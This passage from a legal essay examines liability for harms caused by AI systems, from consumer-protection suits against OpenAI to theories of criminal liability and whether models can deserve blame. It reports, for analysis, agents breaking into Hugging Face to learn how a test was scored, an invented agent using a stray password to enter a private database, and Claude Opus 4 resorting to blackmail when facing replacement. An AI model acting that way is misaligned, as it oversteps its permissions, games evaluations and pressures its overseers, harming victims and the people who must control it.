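BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

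A deception claim depends on whether what a company told the public matches what its product did. The states do not have to show that ChatGPT recognised a suicidal teenager, or that it could have refused him. But what OpenAI knew may matter, depending on each state's main consumer statute. Iowa's attorney general can obtain an injunction over a false claim without proving that the company knew it was false. Idaho's statute applies if the company knew or should have known, and one of Arkansas's main provisions covers false statements that a business makes knowingly. One state might therefore need proof of internal warnings that another could do without.

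Florida had sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. The state also alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. That claim could succeed even if the state cannot prove what OpenAI's executives knew.

The kinds of claim that arise in these lawsuits require very different amounts of knowledge from the company.

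| Claim | What the company must have known |
|---|---|
| Defective design | Nothing |
| Failure to warn (California) | The risk, unless the science of the time could have revealed it |
| Deceptive practices | Depends on the state, from nothing to the falsity of the statement |
| Aiding and abetting (Florida) | That another party was doing wrong |
| Punitive damages (California) | That its conduct endangered people, if the claimant does not prove intent to injure |

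What the victim's side knew also matters in a failure-to-warn claim. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this as sufficient at that stage. A claimant who already knew the danger loses such a claim, because a warning would have told her nothing new.

### Proposals for a statutory duty of care

Some lawmakers want to write the company's duty into a statute instead of leaving it to judges. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties and similar disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue over them in federal court, including for a developer's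 failure to take reasonable care in design.

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to connect to the harm. If a company had broken a duty of care, and this had probably influenced its AI system's output, a court could have presumed the causal link. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

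Neither argument quite fits the existing law. The new product liability rules already treat software much like a charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison mainly supports a law that the EU has already passed. Kokalari's rulebook doesn't compensate injured people. The main gap is in harms that the product rules exclude, such as purely financial losses and damage to companies. The withdrawn directive would have helped with some of these. Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It could cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

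Any duty of reasonable care would bring back arguments about what the company should have known and could have done, but it would still not require anyone to examine what the model knew.

### Compensating victims and dividing the blame

The case for ignoring the machine's capacities is mostly practical. An injured person needs money for treatment whether or not the model contained a harm signal. Proving that it did would require experts, access to the model's parameters and a theory of machine knowledge that researchers still dispute. A company can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. If it must pay for every injury a defect causes, it also has a financial reason to prevent those that cost less to avoid than to compensate.

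If the law also ignored what the company knew, it would remove the incentive to leave flagged messages unread, which arose in the *Raine* and Tumbler Ridge cases. Under strict liability, a company pays the same amount for an injury whether or not anyone read the messages, and it saves money when a reviewer prevents one.

The main drawback of strict liability is that it does not vary with the degree of blame. Suppose one company tests its model thoroughly and misses a rare fault, while another finds the same fault and hides it. If each model injures one person in the same way, both companies owe the same compensation. Most people would think the second company deserves worse, but a court that wanted to punish it would have to find out what its managers knew.

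Strict liability also doesn't settle how several companies should divide the damages. If a developer, a modifier and a deployer are all liable under the EU directive for €900,000 in damages, the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. This protects the victim if one of the companies goes bankrupt, but the directive leaves each company's share to national law.

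An equal division would make each company pay €300,000, which is hard to defend if the developer sold a safe model, the modifier weakened its refusals and the deployer ignored a warning. Germany's existing product liability statute makes the shares depend on the circumstances, especially on which party mainly caused the damage. That test would suggest that the modifier should pay the most. To set the deployer's share, a German court would probably also consider when the deployer received the warning and whether it could have withdrawn the model. California's courts, by contrast, generally hold every company in a single defective product's supply chain liable for all the victim's losses, including non-economic ones, and leave the companies to settle the shares among themselves.

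## Proposals that count the machine's own capacities

A court dividing €900,000 in damages among a developer, a modifier and a deployer would not make the model pay a share, because a model owns nothing and is not a legal person. Some legal scholars think courts should still consider what the model could recognise and do. The boldest would put the model on trial, while the more cautious would use its abilities only as evidence about the people who built, modified or used it.

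### Prosecuting the machine

The law professor Gabriel Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three ways of applying criminal law to AI:

1. Perpetration through another: a person uses the machine to commit a crime, as a thief might use a small child, and only the person is guilty.
2. Natural and probable consequence: a person did not plan the crime but should have foreseen that the machine would commit it.
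3. Direct liability: the machine is guilty because it did the prohibited act with the required mental state.

If a machine meets every element of an offence, Hallevy sees "no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". In his later book, *When Robots Kill*, he argued that this would require no major change in legal theory. His main comparison is with companies, which courts convict although they have no bodies or feelings. But a company acts and knows things through its staff, and a fine costs its owners money, whereas a model has no staff and someone else would have to pay any fine.

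Another supporter of prosecution, Ying Hu, would limit it to robots that make morally significant decisions, can communicate them to people, and act without immediate supervision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably meet all three conditions, since they debated in writing whether some of their acts were ethical while nobody was supervising them. That suggests the conditions are too easy to meet.

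Hallevy also thinks a machine that can be guilty should have the usual defences, so a malfunctioning program might plead something like insanity. Suppose a prosecutor charged s1.1-7B over the credit card plan, and the court accepted damaged parameters in place of a disease of the mind. The M'Naghten test would not help the model, since it had written that the request was a problem. Under a control test, its lawyer could argue that the extra training had left it unable to refuse, and the prosecutor could answer that it still refused about a fifth of similar requests.

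For a human defendant, the difference between a conviction and an acquittal by reason of insanity matters because it may decide whether he goes to prison or to a hospital. It would hardly matter for s1.1-7B, because the sensible order after either verdict would be to withdraw the model or retrain it with the 50 safety examples. A court can order a company to do that without trying the model.

### What a responsible machine would need

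In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) examine which mental capacities a machine would need to be held criminally responsible. They divide the mental part of an intentional crime into cognition and volition. By volition they mean the intention to do the act, not the ability to refrain. Webb has volition in their sense, because he meant to kill, but he says he lacked the ability to refrain.

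To have cognition, a machine must take in facts about its surroundings, combine them into a picture of the situation and predict what may happen next. A chess computer does this for a chessboard. Lagioia and Sartor explain intention with a design in which a program stores its beliefs, goals and plans separately. They imagine a program that has 15 minutes to find a song at the lowest price. After searching, it stores the belief that one seller is cheapest. Its intention is the plan it then selects, which is to buy from that seller.

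A language model has no such labelled stores for an investigator to inspect. Lagioia and Sartor suggest that a court could instead rely on the system's own account of its reasons, which may be false, or presume that the system intended whatever it knew was highly likely to follow from its act. The presumption is easier to apply, but courts use it for people because they already assume that people have intentions.

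Even a machine that intended a crime might not be responsible for it. Lagioia and Sartor consider three further capacities: awareness of what it is doing and what will result, an understanding of the rules and of how a penalty would affect its interests, and a moral motive to comply. They require only the first two. They compare a machine with only those two to a "partial psychopath", who knows the rules and fears punishment but feels no moral reason to obey. Courts generally hold such people responsible.

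Morse has argued that these people should be detained rather than punished. Lagioia and Sartor reply that such an argument rests on a person's rights, which a machine does not have. Their reply removes one objection to punishing machines, but it also weakens the case for punishing them, because if nothing done to a machine can wrong it, punishing it is hard to tell apart from repairing it.

They test their ideas on the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that two members of an artists' group set up in 2014 to spend $100 in Bitcoin a week on a hidden online market. It bought jeans, cigarettes, a set of fire-brigade keys and ten ecstasy pills, which went on show in Switzerland. The authorities seized the program and the pills, but the prosecutor dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised. The Shopper chose its purchases at random, so it neither recognised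 that the pills were illegal nor could have decided against buying them, and therefore had none of the capacities that would make a drug buyer guilty.

A more capable machine makes the question harder. Lagioia and Sartor compare a medical robot that kills a patient by giving a drug without knowing about the patient's allergy with one that knows about the allergy and gives the drug anyway to save the cost of treatment. As with the agents that Lynch and colleagues tested, the difference helps engineers decide what to repair, but it doesn't require a trial.

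They imagine penalties such as fining the machine from a fund it owns or banning it from a market where it trades. They do not recommend these penalties, and call the idea "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative under the present circumstances". They also describe a simpler arrangement. If a trading program commits fraud, the state fines its user, who deducts the money from the sum the program is designed to maximise. A program that could respond to a fine from a court would also respond to this deduction.

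### What punishing an AI could achieve

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea seriously but reject it. They focus on "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine does something that would be a crime for a person and nobody behind it can be shown to be criminally at fault. Their example is a variation on the Darknet Shopper. Volunteers around the world write a program that buys necessities for student rooms. The program learns to look for bargains on new sites and to classify more items as necessities, and it eventually buys ecstasy. No programmer intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it.

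They see two possible benefits in convicting the program. One is deterrence, which would probably have to work through people. A developer who expects a court to order the destruction of a profitable system has a reason to build it more carefully, whether or not the system minds being destroyed. The other benefit is expressive, because a conviction publicly condemns what happened.

Victims may want that condemnation. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI fails to meet public expectations, and call for research into what would satisfy people harmed by AI. A bereaved parent might find little comfort in the deletion of one version of a chatbot if the company had already replaced it with another.

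Abbott and Sarch weigh these benefits against several drawbacks. Punishing an AI may harm innocent people who own or depend on it. It may also confuse the public about what kind of thing an AI is, and treating a machine as an offender may lead to treating it as a holder of rights. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishment, but that modest changes to the criminal law for people, with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

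Their conclusion is convincing on deterrence, since a regulator can take a system off the market without convicting it. It is less complete on condemnation, because when no person did anything blameworthy, a civil judgment compensates the victim but condemns nobody. Perhaps nobody deserves condemnation in such cases, as when a careful driver's tyre bursts and someone is hurt.

### Operational agency

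Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, do not want to try the machine or make it a legal person. They would examine its abilities after a harm has occurred and use them as evidence about the people involved. Three features of the system stand in for three elements of human fault:

| Feature of the AI system | What it is evidence of | Where a lawyer would look |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The rewards used in training, the instructions, the training examples |
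| Predictive processing | Foresight | Risk scores, logged warnings, test reports |
| Safety architecture | Care, or the lack of it | Filters, approval steps, available designs that were safer |

They then draw a graph in which each person, company and AI agent is a point and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label that describes the influence, such as "system design" or "user's instruction", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light that shows how much the influence matters for blame. The AI agent can never be liable, so its arrows connect the harm to the people behind it.

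Their worked example, a research program that copies protected material, has only a developer and a user, so an invented case with more parties shows the method better. A developer releases a general model. A fine-tuner, a modifier in the terms used here, trains it to collect market data. A deployer sells the result to businesses as a research agent. The user, who owns a furniture shop, asks it what rival shops charge. The agent finds a password in a public file, writes that the password is probably not meant for it, enters a rival's private database and copies the details of 20,000 customers.

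Suppose the evidence is as follows.

| Arrow | Goal | Foresight | Care | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to agent | Trained for general use, with no reward for taking private data | Tests had shown that agents sometimes get around access limits | Trained the model to refuse, and warned that further training could undo this | Light to moderate |
| Fine-tuner to agent | Rewarded every record collected, with no penalty for unauthorised access | The agent had used stray passwords in trial runs | Did not test refusals afterwards | Heavy |
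| Deployer to agent | Promised customers the most complete data available | Its classifier had flagged two similar attempts that week | Let the agent continue after a flag | Heavy |
| User to agent | Made an ordinary, lawful request | Could not see what the agent was doing | Had no means of stopping it | Light |

How much responsibility each person bears depends on the facts. If the shop owner had told the agent to get past any login it met, the owner would also bear heavy responsibility. If the classifier had never flagged anything before, the deployer would bear less. Either change would alter the evidence about the people but not the agent's abilities.

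The table is a useful checklist for a claimant's lawyer, who might otherwise sue the deployer and overlook the fine-tuner. But it does not produce percentages, so two experts could agree on every fact in it and still disagree about whether the fine-tuner should pay half of the damages or three-quarters. Mukherjee and Chang accept that judges and jurors would have to set the weights, and compare this with other balancing tests that courts already use.

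Their treatment of goals assumes that a system's goals reflect what its makers wanted. That assumption fits the fine-tuner, which chose to reward every record, but it fits OpenAI's agents less well. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, a goal nobody at OpenAI had given them, so a court that inferred the company's intent from their goals would get it wrong.

Foresight is a bigger problem. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of a risk described in its model's training data. But a large model's training data describes almost every risk that people have written about, so the developer would count as knowing about nearly all of them. Warnings in a log are better evidence if they came early enough. The agent's remark about the password appeared seconds before the theft, after every company had made its choices, so it does not prove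 that anyone foresaw the theft. It does suggest that a program reading the agent's reasoning could have stopped it.

The same difficulty arises in one of Mukherjee and Chang's real cases. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang cite Cruise's later investigation and recall as proof that the company should have known of the fault, but those documents show what Cruise learned afterwards. Their stronger evidence is that rival companies had published designs in which a car stops after a collision. In criminal law terms, the taxi's failure was one of knowledge, but the case against Cruise depends on what its engineers could have built.

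### Innocent agents

When someone commits a crime through a child, or through a person who is insane or has been deceived, criminal courts can already treat the one who acts as an innocent agent and convict the person behind them as the perpetrator. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's small son gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, though neither the nurse nor the boy was guilty of anything. International criminal law has a similar rule, which *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists as "perpetration through another person".

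The two capacities can decide whether an actor is innocent. Suppose someone who knew about Webb's disorder had given him a weapon and sent him to the neighbour's door. In Germany, where Webb's loss of control excuses him, the person who sent him could be guilty of killing through him. In an American federal court, Webb himself is guilty, so the person who sent him would be his accomplice.

With an AI system there is no need to decide this, because no court would convict it. Lagioia and Sartor explain that the person's guilt depends on what the machine did and what the person had in mind. If the artists had programmed the Darknet Shopper to buy ecstasy, they would have bought it themselves through the Shopper, just as a man who orders his dog to attack someone commits the assault himself.

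The doctrine does not cover a developer who intended no harm, because it attributes the machine's act to the developer but does not establish a guilty mind. A prosecutor would need an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, and proof that someone at the company was reckless or negligent. The prosecutor would also have to connect that fault to the harm, which is difficult if a modifier or a user made a deliberate choice in between. Manslaughter can be committed recklessly or negligently, but many computer crimes cannot. The main American hacking statute applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authority, so carelessness about what an agent might break into is not enough.

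Hallevy's second model, natural and probable consequence, is meant to fill this gap. In its traditional form, as Lagioia and Sartor describe it, a gang plans a robbery without violence, one member shoots a guard, and the others are liable for the killing because it was foreseeable. The rule applies to people who had already agreed to commit a crime, and most developers have not. Some jurisdictions have also narrowed it. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a companion's further crime is only evidence of intending it, and California has stopped using the doctrine to convict people of murder.

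Lagioia and Sartor would widen recklessness instead. A person who knew that a system might commit crimes of some general kind would be liable for the particular crime it committed, even if they had not imagined that crime. In the Hugging Face break-in, this could cover staff who restarted the tests knowing that agents had already taken over an internal system. It could also cover anyone who tests a model's hacking skills, since the purpose of such tests is to find out what the model might do. Legislators would have to define acceptable risk in advance, because criminal law may not punish conduct that was lawful at the time.

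### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a learning machine whose behaviour its maker could neither predict nor control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a version in which the innocent agents are human. A user gives an AI agent a lawful instruction, but the agent goes beyond it and hires people through a website for odd jobs. One photographs a warehouse and another collects a parcel, and together they unknowingly carry out a theft. The workers have no guilty mind, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the law does not recognise the AI as having a mind.

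In a real case, the law found a person guilty but did not address the machine's role. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It answered "I'm impressed" and later called his purpose "very wise". Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human friend who had written the same words would probably have been guilty of encouraging him.

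Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability is reasonable for a developer but harsh for a courier paid a few pounds to move a box, whom the innocent-agent doctrine exists to protect.

The gap is also narrower than it first appears. Krook writes that a developer cannot be responsible because it cannot predict what the agent will do, but negligence requires only that a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm. A developer can know that an agent trained to attack computers should not have an open route to the internet without predicting which company it will attack. Mukherjee and Chang say that strict product liability is unavailable because courts often refuse to treat software as a product, but the new EU rules do treat it as one, and a court in Florida partly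 did so in *Garcia*.

The remaining gap is mostly in criminal law, in cases where no one was even careless or where many people were each slightly careless. Prosecutors may then charge whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company's engineers had helped cause the crash, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, the only person in the car, who had been distracted and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

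### Whether a model can deserve blame

If a model could itself deserve blame, the gap in responsibility would be smaller. Porter (2024) argues in *Moral Agency in Silico* that language models already have part of what blame requires. The argument starts from compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything they do. On this view, freedom depends on whether someone can weigh reasons, act on their values and change course when the reasons change. A machine could do all of this without being conscious.

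Porter gave models moral dilemmas, then added a personal relationship or social pressure and asked them to reconsider. The models were set to give the same answer to the same prompt, so any change had to come from the new information. The models revised their judgements and corrected inconsistencies, and Porter concludes that they show features of moral agency.

But a model that changes its answer is not always responding to a good reason. If it abandons a sound judgement because others disapprove, it may only be easy to lead, just as a person who did so would be weak. The dilemmas also test what a model says should happen, so they are better evidence of receptivity to reasons than of reactivity, the ability to act on them. The agents provide better evidence of reactivity. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 showed more restraint when it saw clues that it had no permission to attack. If blame required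 only regular responsiveness to reasons, some models would come close to qualifying, at least for some kinds of reason.

#### Understanding that something is wrong

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) distinguishes following a rule from being committed to it. Training can make a model refuse certain requests and repeat certain warnings, but a committed agent also accepts criticism when it breaks the rule and tries to do better. On this account, a system without that commitment merely conforms when it obeys and is incompetent when it does not, and neither deserves praise or blame.

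Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing for the commitment through behaviour. When a committed agent's abilities change, it finds another way to pursue its aim as well as it can. For example, someone committed to keeping promises who notices that their memory is failing will start to keep a diary. He thinks looking for the commitment inside a model is unpromising, because attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal numbers have failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence.

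The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested would probably do badly on such a test. After further training weakened their refusals, they did not find another way to avoid helping with requests they still recognised as harmful, so their earlier refusals look like a habit that training wore away. A future system could still pass Fleig-Goldstein's test. Both he and Webb's lawyer would need a theory of which internal limits should count as excuses, and he admits that this theory is still to be worked out.

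#### Having something to lose

A penalty is supposed to matter to whoever receives it. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that until recently anything that could give reasons for its acts could also answer for them, but that language models can give reasons without being able to answer for what they do. A commenter adds that a model cannot make amends, cannot suffer a penalty and does not persist as one coherent thing.

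Models sometimes act as if they had something to lose. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement, and the Hugging Face agents expressed worry about a failing score. These cases show that the prospect of a bad result can influence a model's conduct, which may be enough for deterrence. They are weaker evidence that the result would be bad for the model, especially if Anthropic is right that the blackmail came from stories about AI.

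It is also unclear whom to punish. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, and the conversation in which one of them did harm may have ended months before a trial. Deleting the model's parameters would end every copy, including those that had refused the same request, whereas courts do not imprison people for sharing an upbringing with an offender.

#### Training that others chose

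A model's makers selected the examples and rewards that shaped its behaviour, so blaming the model can seem like blaming a puppet. But people don't choose their genes or childhood either, and they are still responsible for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza try to explain the difference between a person and a puppet by requiring, in addition to responsiveness, that the process that led to the act be the agent's own. An adult who has knowingly lived with a bad temper for years has had a chance to make it their own or to work against it. A model that gives a harmful answer the day after its last training run has had no such chance.

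Unlike parents, a model's developers can also retrain it after the harm and remove the trait that caused it. They would therefore remain responsible even if the machine deserved some blame, which this does not rule out.

The case that models can know an act is harmful is stronger than the case that they can refrain from it, because their recognition of harm is harder to undo than their refusals. To be blameworthy, a model would also need commitments of its own and something at stake, and there is little evidence yet that any model has either.

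### Whether blaming the model protects its makers

Lawyers worry most that if a model can be guilty, a company can blame it. This objection does not depend on the philosophy above. Mukherjee and Chang review the debate over legal personhood for AI and side with the critics, who call an electronic person a "legal black hole" that would absorb human responsibility and could not truly be punished. The European Parliament recommended in 2017 that the EU consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and California's AB 316 bars the related defence that the AI acted autonomously.

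The danger is greatest if the model has its own money. Suppose a company sets up a trading agent as a separate legal person with a fund of €100,000, and the agent causes €900,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims lose €800,000 while the company keeps its earlier profits. Compulsory insurance could cover the difference, but the law might as well require the company to buy that insurance.

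Supporters of AI liability can answer that convicting a company does not protect the manager who ordered the crime, and that convicting a machine need not protect its maker either. Hallevy intends his three models to work together, so that a court could convict both. That is possible on paper, but in practice, the more a court says about the machine's own understanding and choice, the easier it becomes for a defence lawyer to describe the human as a distant influence. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, by contrast, the less capacity the machine has, the more clearly the act belongs to the person who used it.
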